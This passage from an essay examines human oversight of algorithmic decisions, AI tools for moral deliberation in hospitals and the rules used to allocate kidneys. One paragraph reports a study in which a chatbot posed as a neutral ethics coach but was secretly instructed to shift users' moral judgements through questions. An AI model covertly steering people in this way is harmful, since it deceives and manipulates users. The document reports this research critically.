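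A court ruling has partly closed that gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that such a score counts as an automated decision if the banks give it a determining role. So adding a person at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that followed its program's score in practice, though the ruling was only about credit. Under British law, the test is now explicitly whether a decision had any "meaningful human involvement".

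The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. The digital-rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. In October 2026, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that the member states had agreed on their position, but talks with the European Parliament had to wait until Parliament agreed on its own.

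### Can reviewers correct the score?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that staff could depart from the output, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from the available research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that promising oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that a tool suits the decision and that their staff can oversee it effectively, then to submit that evidence to public review.

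Green was writing before chatbots became common, and the research was mostly about tools that predict an outcome, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The proposal is still relevant, though, because Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify any test of whether overseers catch mistakes.

Two studies from the same period found more hopeful results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. For each call, a program produces a score from 1 to 20 based on the estimated chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The program uses county records but not what the caller has just told the staff.

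*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a software fault that had given some calls wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions at the same agency and interviewed the staff. If the agency had followed the scores alone, the share of cases it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When staff made the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Staff said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they knew the program handled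 badly.

Staff made this correction by adding information the program never had, which is what human review is meant to do. But a smaller racial gap doesn't prove that individual decisions were better, and the effect on predictive accuracy was less clear. Both studies also come from one agency, where staff had listened to the caller and so had much more information than a doctor who sees only the finished form and a score.

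Judges have a poorer record when they overrule algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have.

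In these figures, a decision counts as good if it correctly predicts whether the defendant will commit misconduct before trial. Suppose a judge releases a woman because she is the only carer of a small child, and accepts a slightly higher risk that she will miss her court date. If she does miss it, the release counts as a mistake, even though the judge may have weighed the values well. So although the results are strong evidence about judges' predictions, they are only weak evidence about their moral judgement.

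Reviewers may also add something that shouldn't count. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Mussie (2026) describes research on the care of older patients in Ethiopia, where religious commitments and the family's involvement strongly shaped decisions. A program trained elsewhere would probably miss both, and a local doctor could take them into account. But the family's views sometimes outweighed the patient's preferences. A doctor who overrules the program to satisfy the family might be considering an important relationship that the program missed, or might be helping relatives silence the patient. Two doctors might disagree about which it was, and such inconsistency is one reason some people prefer fixed rules.

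### What German doctors expect

In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany, who often treat patients unable to decide for themselves. The doctors imagined a program in their hospital's computer system that predicts what such a patient would want. It would be used when there is no valid advance directive and the patient's wishes are largely unknown.

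The doctors were sceptical but didn't reject the idea outright. More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to be able to retrace how the program reached its result. In written comments from 394 of them, the most common hopes were for faster decisions (122 doctors) and more objective ones (88). The most common fear was that the program would dehumanise decisions (146). Another 55 worried that doctors, especially inexperienced ones, would rely on it too much, and 46 expected wrong predictions.

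Some of the comments describe oversimplification precisely. One doctor feared discrimination against disabled people, because many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want maximum treatment. Another valued ethics consultations because staff and relatives step back from the pressures of time and money. They ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient would want it, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" between two other tasks doesn't stop to consider these questions.

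The doctors viewed human ethics support more favorably. About 82% worked in a hospital that offered it, and 59% of those had used it. Of those without it, 92% saw a need for it.

The survey recruited doctors online, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most, and 69% were men. They responded to a short description of a program none of them had used. Their scepticism doesn't show that they would resist its advice, because people in the experiments on moral advice often followed advisers they distrusted.

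### Does a person have to bear the moral weight?

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing certain high-stakes decisions to AI degrades human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. The argument concerns relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctors and patients or judges and defendants. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who understands what it will do to that patient's life. Susienka calls this "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. An AI can't give it, because it shares none of our vulnerability and can't take responsibility for applying a conclusion to a person.

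On this view, doctors and judges who merely report an output also get less practice in asking whether the usual answer is right, and citizens who do the same may stop feeling responsible for their society. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

The argument is most persuasive when the program and the doctor would make the same decision, because then having a human decide doesn't reduce accuracy. If a program predicted patients' wishes much better than doctors and relatives do, a right to a human decision would leave more people with treatment they would have refused, which is also disrespectful. In an earlier survey that the German researchers cite, patients supported using a preference predictor but wanted their relatives' judgement to prevail if the two disagreed. Many people may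 therefore accept some loss of accuracy to have someone close to them decide, though the patients surveyed may also have doubted that the program was more accurate.

Susienka also claims that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", which goes too far. The woman's daughter would surely want to know how often chemotherapy helps patients like her mother, though she could reasonably resent a doctor who offered nothing more.

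A hospital might have a doctor review every recommendation, but if the doctor has ninety seconds per case and approves nearly everything, the doctor is responsible for the decisions only in name. Susienka doubts that reviewers would often overrule an AI, given the pressure to conform, and quotes a 2019 report for the Council of Europe by Karen Yeung. Yeung warns that such people risk becoming "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Mussie likewise argues that oversight can stay formally intact while real authority moves to the tool.

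This reply seriously weakens the case for rushed review, but not the dignity argument. If patients are entitled to a person who takes their situation seriously, a signature isn't enough, and a hospital that can't give the doctor time to do this shouldn't describe the decision as the doctor's. Even a rushed reviewer offers something a program can't, because the daughter can find the doctor the next morning and demand an explanation. That is valuable to her, but it may be unfair to a doctor who had no realistic chance to disagree.

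### When review works

Review has worked best where the reviewer knew something relevant that the program didn't. The hotline staff had heard the caller, and the judges who improved on the algorithm seemed to use information it didn't have. This suggests that the reviewer for the woman with cancer should be someone who has met her and talked to her daughter, rather than a specialist in another building who receives the completed form.

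*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader analysis of 106 experiments, supports this. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to gain from working together when the people were already better at the task than the AI. In the chemotherapy case, relatives and nurses know more than any program about how the patient reacts to needles, so review is most likely to help if it concentrates on such facts.

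When people see the tool's suggestion also matters. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing its suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, but they liked these designs less. Deciding first wouldn't prevent false confirmation, so a doctor whose first view matches the program's still needs a reason to keep looking. The hospital could require a conversation with the family before anyone opens the program.

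Reviewers also need real power to disagree. The hotline staff could overrule even the scores that required a supervisor's approval. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would go further and prohibit forced automation, give clinical judgement priority and leave final authority with the clinician. They derive these requirements from the moral purpose of medicine and haven't tested them. A hospital could run its own test by putting a signed refusal of chemotherapy in the notes of several practice cases, leaving it out of the program's input, and counting how many doctors find it before they approve "treat: 0.8".

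## Can a tool support moral deliberation without giving a verdict?

Care organisations in the Netherlands and some other European countries already help staff with moral decisions without telling them what to do. In moral case deliberation, a group discusses a real case that one member brings. A trained facilitator keeps the discussion in order but gives no advice. Sessions take about 90 minutes and have room for 8 to 12 people (Hartman, Metselaar and colleagues, 2018, *Developing an ethics support tool for dealing with dilemmas around client autonomy*). Several proposed AI tools would do part of the facilitator's job.

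### A deliberation about a dying mother

Spronk, Stolper and Widdershoven (2016), in *Tragedy in moral case deliberation*, describe a case from a Dutch university hospital. A 38-year-old woman, 20 weeks pregnant, was dying of a brain tumour and clearly wanted to continue the pregnancy. Doctors could use a feeding tube and antibiotics to improve the child's chances, or they could give only comfort care. The staff discussed the choice with the "dilemma method", which has ten steps:

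1. The facilitator introduces the meeting.
2. Someone involved presents the case.
3. The group words the moral question as a choice between two options that exclude each other.
4. Participants ask questions until they can imagine being in the presenter's position.
5. They list what matters to each person involved and what it would require staff to do.
6. They look for alternatives.
7. Everyone makes an individual choice and explains it.
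8. The group discusses the differences.
9. It draws a conclusion.
10. It evaluates the meeting.

The group also has to name the harm each option would do, so that it doesn't overlook the moral remainder. In this case, the feeding tube would cause needless suffering, and comfort care would leave the child with poor prospects. When participants chose individually, they said which values their choice would fail to honour and how the team could repair the damage. Spronk and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between "the obvious question" of what to do and "the tragic question" of what one must give up; METHAD's score addresses only the first.

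The group agreed to propose comfort care to the patient, mainly because a healthy child was unlikely. To limit the damage, they decided to explain the proposal to her and her family at home, since a trip to the hospital would be too much for her. The visit never took place because her GP took over communication with the family. Naming an obligation doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry it out as planned. The group met again in the 27th week, when the child had a better chance of surviving, and arranged an ultrasound at her home. It showed that the child had died, and the woman died that evening.

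A year later, Spronk and colleagues interviewed ten of the twelve professionals who had attended. They found that the meetings had clarified the dilemma and helped people understand each other's views. Two of the ten didn't feel supported by the method, and one of them found it contrived to write out pros and cons that doctors weigh in their heads all the time. Another participant thought the discussion rather businesslike and wanted more room for emotion.

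These interviews are good evidence of how the meetings felt, but they can't show that the group reached a better decision than an ordinary staff meeting would have. Everyone who attended was a health professional, so they had to describe what mattered to the woman on her behalf.

### The Moral Compass and METAP

Few wards can find 90 minutes and a facilitator for every hard case. Hartman and colleagues therefore analysed 28 deliberations at a large Dutch care organisation and turned the results into the Moral Compass, a 23-page booklet that one person can work through in 15 to 30 minutes. It covers a single problem, which is whether to follow a client's wish or intervene. It asks six questions, shortened here:

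1. What is your dilemma?
2. What makes you doubt?
3. What is important to the client, to you and to the others involved, and what do the rules require?
4. Taking all of that into account, what is most valuable to you here, and which actions go with it?
5. What is a disadvantage of the course you have chosen, and can you do anything to compensate for it?
6. Can you deal with your dilemma now?

The fifth question serves the same purpose as naming the harm in a group deliberation. The booklet avoids words such as "value" and "harm" because care staff found them discouraging. It also contains suggestions from the earlier deliberations, where people often chose neither of the original options. Some carers realised they couldn't grant a client's wish but could honour the value behind it in another way. For example, if the woman with dementia asks to go home, she may mostly want to see someone she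 knows, which ward staff can arrange.

Three focus groups tried a draft of the booklet. Users had trouble applying the questions to their own dilemmas, so the designers added an example with all six answers filled in. Nobody had yet tested whether the booklet improves care. Someone who uses it alone has nobody to object to a weak answer, and Hartman and colleagues ask whether such users learn anything new or simply confirm what they already thought.

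METAP, a Swiss model unrelated to METHAD, uses group discussion only when simpler help fails. A nurse with a moral concern first consults a short guide, then a colleague with some ethics training, then the team in a structured discussion on the ward, and finally an ethics consultant. Meyer-Zehnder, Albisser Schleger and colleagues (2017), in *How to introduce medical ethics at the bedside*, studied METAP's introduction on three intensive care units and two geriatric wards. In 122 questionnaires, staff mostly reported having enough time for the first three steps. But in interviews, lack of time came up 34 times as an obstacle, while ten comments described the discussions as time saved or well spent. The researchers conclude that people find the time once they believe the effort is worthwhile. That is plausible, but 43% of staff didn't return the questionnaire, and those with the least time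 may well be among them. The study measured how well METAP was adopted, but not whether it led to better decisions.

### An assistant that only asks questions

Philosophers proposed AI advisers long before chatbots became common. In one design, by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, users enter their moral principles and the software works out what follows. Someone who wants to be more altruistic might learn that they should give away most of their disposable income. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that people don't have a fixed set of principles to enter, because they form their values partly in response to the situation and the options they face. The kidney studies support this to some extent, since people's choices varied from one day to the next.

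In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, which doesn't need to know the user's principles beforehand. As Poszler and Lange (2024) describe it in *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, the user enters a decision and the assistant asks for reasons. It points out factual errors and gaps in the user's logic, and once the user has decided, it can suggest how to carry the decision out. If the daughter wrote that her mother would never have wanted chemotherapy, the assistant might ask what her mother actually said and whether her mother was thinking of a situation like this one.

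Lara and Deckers proposed a design, and researchers have since built similar language-model assistants. In *Why This and Not That?*, a 2026 study approved at Delft University of Technology, an assistant helped people reflect on personal decisions and told anyone who asked for its opinion that it couldn't give one. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compared two question-asking assistants built on the same model. One chose its next question based on the conversation and a fixed set of instructions. The other also kept a profile of the user's thinking and used it to decide whether to open a new topic or go deeper into an old one. This comparison can show whether the profile helps, but not whether questions help more than advice.

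Questions can also steer people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that posed as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but was secretly instructed to change the user's rating of how immoral an event was. It was to raise low ratings by emphasising considerations such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives, and to lower high ones by bringing up motives and the pressure of the situation. It was told to do this through questions and comparisons, without judging the user, and the resulting changes lasted.

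A hospital's tool could steer people in the same way without anyone intending it. An assistant that keeps asking how much the patient would suffer, but never what she might do with the extra months, makes a case for comfort care without recommending it. The hospital can check for this by entering the same case twice, once with a user who leans towards chemotherapy and once with a user who leans against it, and comparing how strongly the assistant challenges each one.

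### Several theories, or evidence for each option

Other designs give the user material to think about, such as what several moral theories imply. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), Yaacov discusses two systems that start this way. The first writes a short recommendation from each of several ethical perspectives, then merges them into one response. The second scores every possible action from five perspectives and picks one largely by its combined score. Yaacov objects that such methods "flatten the moral landscape". They rely on weights or scores from an initial description of the case, and a serious discussion often changes that description.

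Yaacov proposes a system that builds arguments from many perspectives, revises its description of the case as it goes, and then weighs the reasons and decides. Nobody has tested it, and it also ends in a verdict. A designer could stop any of these systems before the last step and show the separate arguments. Even then, labels such as "deontology" may not help much. Telling a daughter that "deontology opposes chemotherapy" is less useful than telling her that the patient refused it in writing. A single theory can also support both sides, as when the duty to do good favours both extending the patient's life by months and keeping her comfortable.

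In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a design without theories, called "evaluative AI". The user decides which options to consider, and the tool sets out the evidence for and against each one without recommending any. A doctor could therefore add the milder regimen to the list. Miller's paper argued for the approach but didn't test it on users. The approach suits diagnosis particularly well, because a test result makes one disease more likely than another. The tool could also report how often patients with dementia complete a course of chemotherapy, but a promise to a dying mother isn't evidence in that sense, so the tool would have to present it as a different kind of reason.

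Commit-first interfaces, like the one in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meal ingredients, make people decide before they see any advice. The designs in that experiment helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others, so a hospital shouldn't expect them to work equally well for everyone. In the dilemma method, participants likewise make their own choice, at step seven, before comparing it with other people's.

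### AI participants in a group discussion

A person who uses a booklet or chatbot alone has no colleagues to disagree with. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to provide some by putting groups of three science and engineering students into an online discussion with three GPT-4o agents. They instructed one agent to emphasise care for people at the margins, another to emphasise duties and worst cases, and the third to emphasise what was practical. A fourth agent managed turns and wrote summaries. Each group discussed a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees. They listed the people it would affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's points of view, picked out the main problems and suggested solutions.

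The 45 students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the session. Their ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences, which are very large gains. But the ratings show how strongly students agreed with statements about themselves, such as that they were aware a design can disadvantage some groups. Anyone who has just spent an hour on that subject is likely to agree more strongly. The study had no comparison group that held the discussion without agents.

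The students rated their human peers above all three agents for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence. They complained that the agents agreed with almost everything and seldom explained their views. This is a serious flaw in a tool meant to supply disagreement. Still, the agents raised points that a group of engineers might have missed. One student kept wondering whether the care agent would be satisfied with a solution. An ethics committee might get some of the same benefit from an agent that always argues for someone absent from the discussion.

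### Can language models find a third option?

Groups that deliberate often find options beyond the original two. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested whether language models can do this too. They collected 307 dilemmas with two options each, about half adapted from film plots and half about choices an AI system might face. They then added a compromise and a reframed alternative to each. A compromise keeps something important from both sides, such as a short trial of the milder regimen with a fixed date for stopping. A reframed alternative changes the conflict, for example by asking whether a nurse could give the treatment at home.

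Graduate students or graduates wrote the added alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. People chose an alternative 60.4% of the time when humans had written it and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. Two of the four options were added alternatives, so random picks would give 50%, and people's preference for them was fairly modest. The 15 language models chose human-written alternatives 41.0% of the time and GPT-5's 82.0% of the time. The two groups of dilemmas were different, which may explain part of that gap. But people responded to both groups in nearly the same way, so something about GPT-5's writing probably also affected the models' choices. A hospital therefore shouldn't use one language model to judge a compromise proposed by another.

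The researchers also had evaluators compare alternatives from four sources on 100 cases. The table shows how often each source won, so 50% is average.

| Source | Compromise: overall | Compromise: feasibility | Reframed: overall | Reframed: feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
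| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models clearly beat the human writers overall. However, GPT-5's reframed alternatives, the most popular of all, seemed hardly more feasible than the human ones, and Qwen's seemed less feasible than the human ones. Expert ratings showed a similar pattern. GPT-5's compromises scored 88.5 out of 100 for having a clear trade-off rule, against 57.8 for the human ones, but they led by only 85.3 to 80.0 for fitting the facts of the scenario.

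The human writers weren't experienced ethicists or nurses, and each alternative was a sentence of about 25 words that nobody tried to carry out. Someone on the ward would know, for example, that the patient's daughter works nights and can't supervise treatment at home. Compromise also isn't always desirable, since giving a Jehovah's Witness half of a refused blood transfusion still violates the refusal. In the advice dilemmas about safety and security, both the people and the models rarely chose the alternatives. A model is most useful here for suggesting options that people who know the patient can reject.

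### What the tests measured

Poszler and Lange reviewed 45 publications on how decision-support systems affect people's ethical decisions. They distinguish systems that guide users through their own reasoning from systems that direct them towards an outcome fixed by built-in principles. They expect guiding systems to improve deliberation and directing systems to weaken people's moral skills, and suggest that companies build guiding systems where possible. Their prediction is reasonable, but only five of the 45 publications reported empirical research. They also treat guidance as neutral, but the chatbot posing as a neutral coach shows that it is not always so.

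One of the empirical studies supports a modest version of the idea. Ebrahimi and Hassanein gave users of a data-analysis tool demographic details about the people in the data, but no advice, and the users became more likely to recognise that their decision had a moral side.

Most other tests of designs that give no verdict asked people about their experience or had them rate themselves. Of the designs described here, only the commit-first interfaces have evidence of better decisions. Those decisions were about food, where nutritional facts determined the right answer.

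### What a tool could return for the woman with dementia

For the woman with cancer, a tool that withheld its advice, as Hubbard and colleagues propose for tragic choices, could first ask the doctor to write down a provisional view and what would change it. It could then return questions like these:

- What did she say about illness and dying before she had dementia, and did she write any of it down?
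- What frightens her about the hospital, and who has seen how she reacts to a needle?
- Who would look after her during the treatment, and can they manage?
- What would your choice cost her, her son or her daughter, and what could you do about it?
- What matters here that none of these questions covers?

Next would come the competing reasons, each with the facts it depends on. The details here are invented.

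| Reason | Supports | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy may slow the tumour | Chemotherapy | How much time it would add, and what that time would be like |
| She used to say she wanted to live as long as possible | Chemotherapy | Whether she meant a life with advanced dementia |
| Infusions would frighten her and make her sick | Comfort care | Whether a familiar nurse or a milder regimen would help |
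| Her daughter promised her no more hospitals | Comfort care | What exactly she promised, and whether treatment at home would keep the promise |

The tool would also list missing facts. Nobody has searched her papers for a letter refusing treatment, and the oncologist hasn't said whether the milder regimen would work.

Finally, it would separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The son thinks chemotherapy could cure her, which the oncologist can quickly correct. The son and daughter also disagree about whether three more months are worth the distress, which no test result will settle.

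### Missing questions, false balance and busy users

A list of questions leaves things out, just as an input form does. Hartman and colleagues concede that their booklet can't introduce an entirely new value, whereas someone in a group discussion can. The omission does less damage than it would in METHAD, because the doctor still has to make the decision and can consider the promise at any point. But a long, professional-looking list can make people feel they have thought of everything. The open question at the end is a simple safeguard, and a language model can write extra questions for the particular case. Another person who knows the patient is probably still the best safeguard.

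A balanced summary can mislead people by making a settled question look open. Suppose a competent adult refuses a transfusion, and the tool lists three good reasons for giving it and three against. Or suppose a letter turns up in which a patient clearly refused chemotherapy in a situation like her current one. The tool should state prominently that a valid refusal normally decides the matter, rather than list the refusal as one more consideration. Deciding which points are settled is itself a moral judgement, so no tool can avoid verdicts completely, but it can show who made that judgement and why.

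The hardest problem is that busy people may want a verdict. Participants disliked the designs that protected them from wrong suggestions by making them commit to an answer first. A doctor who finds the hospital's tool tiresome can ask a chatbot about the same case and get an answer in seconds. It helps to shorten the tool, as the Moral Compass did, and to reserve it for cases that deserve the effort. Half an hour with the family is little to ask before months of chemotherapy. But a surgeon with a few minutes to place a kidney can't work through six questions, and would be better off with a recommendation that the hospital had thought through beforehand.

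## When is a simple rule better than judging each case afresh?

A hospital that works out its recommendations in advance is close to writing a rule. The early history of kidney treatment shows why people wanted rules, even though rules leave things out by design and so may look like the worst way to handle a moral decision.

In 1960, Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, used a Teflon tube to make long-term dialysis possible. He had four machines and far more dying patients than they could treat. Doctors decided who was medically eligible. A committee of local laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, then chose who would live from the patients' files. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, David Robinson, who studied how the US allocates kidneys, describes the public backlash. The committee had no clear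 rules, and reports suggested that it favoured men who supported families. Patients outside that group would probably have preferred a formula.

### The case for a rule

A rule gives the same answer for two patients who are alike in the relevant respects. People who judge case by case don't reliably do so. The physicians in the Mayo Clinic study agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.77), but if yes and no were about equally common, any two of them still gave opposite answers in roughly one case in nine. On the controversial kidney pairs, members of the public departed from their own usual answer about 13% of the time.

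Doctors on a ward can tolerate one disagreement in nine because they can talk it over. But the US system coordinates about 15,000 kidney transplants a year, according to a talk Robinson gave at Data & Society, a research institute. At the same rate, decisions about more than 1,600 of them would depend on which doctor was on duty.

A patient whom one transplant hospital turns down can sometimes get a successful transplant at another, according to the kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain in ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Husain also cites a study that found a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients got a kidney. Some of that gap reflects surgeons' experience with difficult organs, so it doesn't measure how much doctors disagree about identical patients. But part of it comes from hospitals setting their own criteria for whom to list and which organs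 to accept.

An agency can also publish a rule before applying it, so people can see how it applies to them and object. A computer can apply the rule at any hour. Charm and connections can't affect the result of a formula that uses only a few medical inputs, although those inputs can be biased.

### Four facts about a patient

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the national rules. For each donated kidney, a computer lists the compatible candidates in order. The Kidney Donor Profile Index rates the kidney, and the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score rates how long the candidate is likely to live with a transplant. On both, a lower percentage is better.

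OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the survival formula. For someone without diabetes, it comes to:

raw score = 0.047 × (years of age above 25) + 0.398 (if they have had a transplant before) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.130 (if they are not on dialysis)

Diabetes adds 1.262 and changes the weight of the other terms. OPTN then converts the raw score into a percentage by comparing the candidate with adults on the waiting list. The guide works through three cases:

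| Candidate | Raw score | Survival score | Priority for the best kidneys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23, five years on dialysis, earlier transplant | 0.97 | 9% | Yes |
| Aged 52, not on dialysis, no earlier transplant | 1.44 | 18% | Yes |
| Aged 22, diabetes, nearly seven years on dialysis, earlier transplants | 1.87 | 32% | No |

Candidates with a survival score of 20% or below get priority for the best 20% of kidneys. For all other kidneys, the score has no effect, and the order depends on factors such as waiting time, distance, immune compatibility and whether the candidate is a child.

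The formula is crude. For someone without diabetes, an earlier transplant counts as much as being eight and a half years older (0.398 / 0.047), and all types of diabetes count the same. The committee that commissioned it asked for only four factors, to keep it simple and transparent. The loss in accuracy was surprisingly small. Given two recipients, the score correctly predicts which one will survive longer about 69% of the time, compared with about 72% for a model that uses every available medical factor. With the fuller model, patients could no longer work out their own score on a calculator.

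### The plan to maximise years of life

Under the system of the early 2000s, older patients often received young kidneys that would outlast them, while young patients received old kidneys and later needed another transplant. The first serious proposal for a replacement, LYFT (life years from transplant), would have allocated kidneys to maximise the extra years of life recipients gained.

At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that the plan would punish him for taking care of himself, because he would have ranked higher if his kidneys had failed sooner. His daughters had the same disease and faced the same penalty. A simulation then showed that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. The network dropped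 the plan.

The next proposal would have given the best fifth of kidneys to the candidates likely to live longest and the rest to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government argued that this explicit use of age violated the Age Discrimination Act. The version that took effect in December 2014 kept the rule for the best fifth but replaced age-matching mostly with waiting time. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of the day a hospital listed the patient, which helped people who had reached a specialist late. The racial gap in transplant rates narrowed greatly afterwards.

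Age still counts, but only for the best kidneys. Someone like Grawe, aged 54, without diabetes and not yet on dialysis, would have a raw score of about 1.49 today, close to the cut-off. A year of dialysis would raise it to 1.58, probably just over the cut-off.

Robinson describes the result of the ten-year debate as "earned, mutual acquiescence" among people who had worn each other down, and doesn't claim that everyone agreed. That is a modest achievement, but Seattle's patients had no comparable chance to argue about how the committee would judge them.

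### Deliberate and accidental omissions

Having small children doesn't move a patient up the kidney waiting list, although most people in the studies of hypothetical kidney allocation favoured patients with dependents. Leaving parenthood out oversimplifies the decision, because it matters morally to many people. The omission is still defensible, because somebody would otherwise have to decide whether a grandmother raising two children qualifies, or a man who supports his parents. Those judgments might favour breadwinners, as the Seattle committee's did.

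The law that created the system called for "established medical criteria", but the system also uses at least one other kind of criterion. The National Academies list being a prior living donor among the factors in kidney allocation, and giving past donors priority looks more like Ross's duty of gratitude than a medical criterion.

Other omissions were accidental. Robinson argues that algorithms "direct our moral attention." People spent a decade debating age and benefit, but hardly mentioned geography in the thousands of pages Robinson read. An official analysis found that the donor zone where patients lived affected their chances more than any other factor that shouldn't matter. In November 2017, Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the zones, and within days the network had to stop using them for lungs. It stopped using them for kidneys in March 2021, according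 to the Organ Donation Alliance.

The formula also ranks only people who have reached the list, so even a perfectly fair ranking can't help a patient whom no hospital will list. Nearly half of Americans whom doctors refer for a kidney transplant never begin the process, according to NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026). Regulators grade hospitals on their results, so surgeons have a reason to avoid patients who might struggle to attend check-ups.

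### Skipping the list

Organisations that recover organs can bypass the transplant waiting list when they expect a kidney to deteriorate before anyone near the top accepts it. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, reports that out-of-sequence allocation of organs rose from about 1% in 2019 to 18% in 2024. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

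Kidney allocation offers an unusually good comparison between a rule and discretion, because many donors provide two kidneys. An interview in HCPLive (2026) discusses pairs in which one kidney was allocated in list order and the other wasn't. Recipients of the out-of-sequence kidney were more likely to have private insurance and more education. The comparison shows that discretion with a good purpose can still benefit people who already have advantages, though it doesn't show that anyone meant to favour them. Hospitals that accept difficult kidneys quickly may have wealthier patients.

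Discretion didn't visibly reduce waste either. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 342 in 2020 to 2,927 in 2023, while the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8%. That proportion might have risen further without these transplants.

The dispute has held up the next version of the formula. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) proposed replacing hard boundaries between types of patients, such as the 20% cut-off, with one composite score. One participant in the 2025 public consultation thought it closely resembled LYFT. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, then paused the work until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, according to HRSA's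 *A Year in Review* (2026). By January 2026, a working group had drafted a fast-track procedure for hard-to-place kidneys. HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) mentions no change to kidney allocation, so the 2014 design, with its later amendments, was apparently still in force.

A fast-track procedure needs a rule for when to abandon the rule. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, offer one:

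keep to the list if p ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

Here p is the chance that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list carries a penalty of 1, and bypassing people needlessly carries a penalty of β. Pollack and colleagues mainly use a β of 0.5, which means keeping to the list only when p is at least two thirds. Someone who thinks needlessly bypassing patients is twice as bad as risking a kidney would set β at 2 and keep to the list whenever p is at least one third.

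The program settled 93.5% of test kidneys with explicit medical rules and set aside the other 6.5% for review because its estimates of p were too uncertain or its two models conflicted. Moral doubt about β never triggered a review, even though β affects the decision for every kidney near the cutoff. But the value of β is at least stated, so people can argue about it.

### Can a moral decision be accurate?

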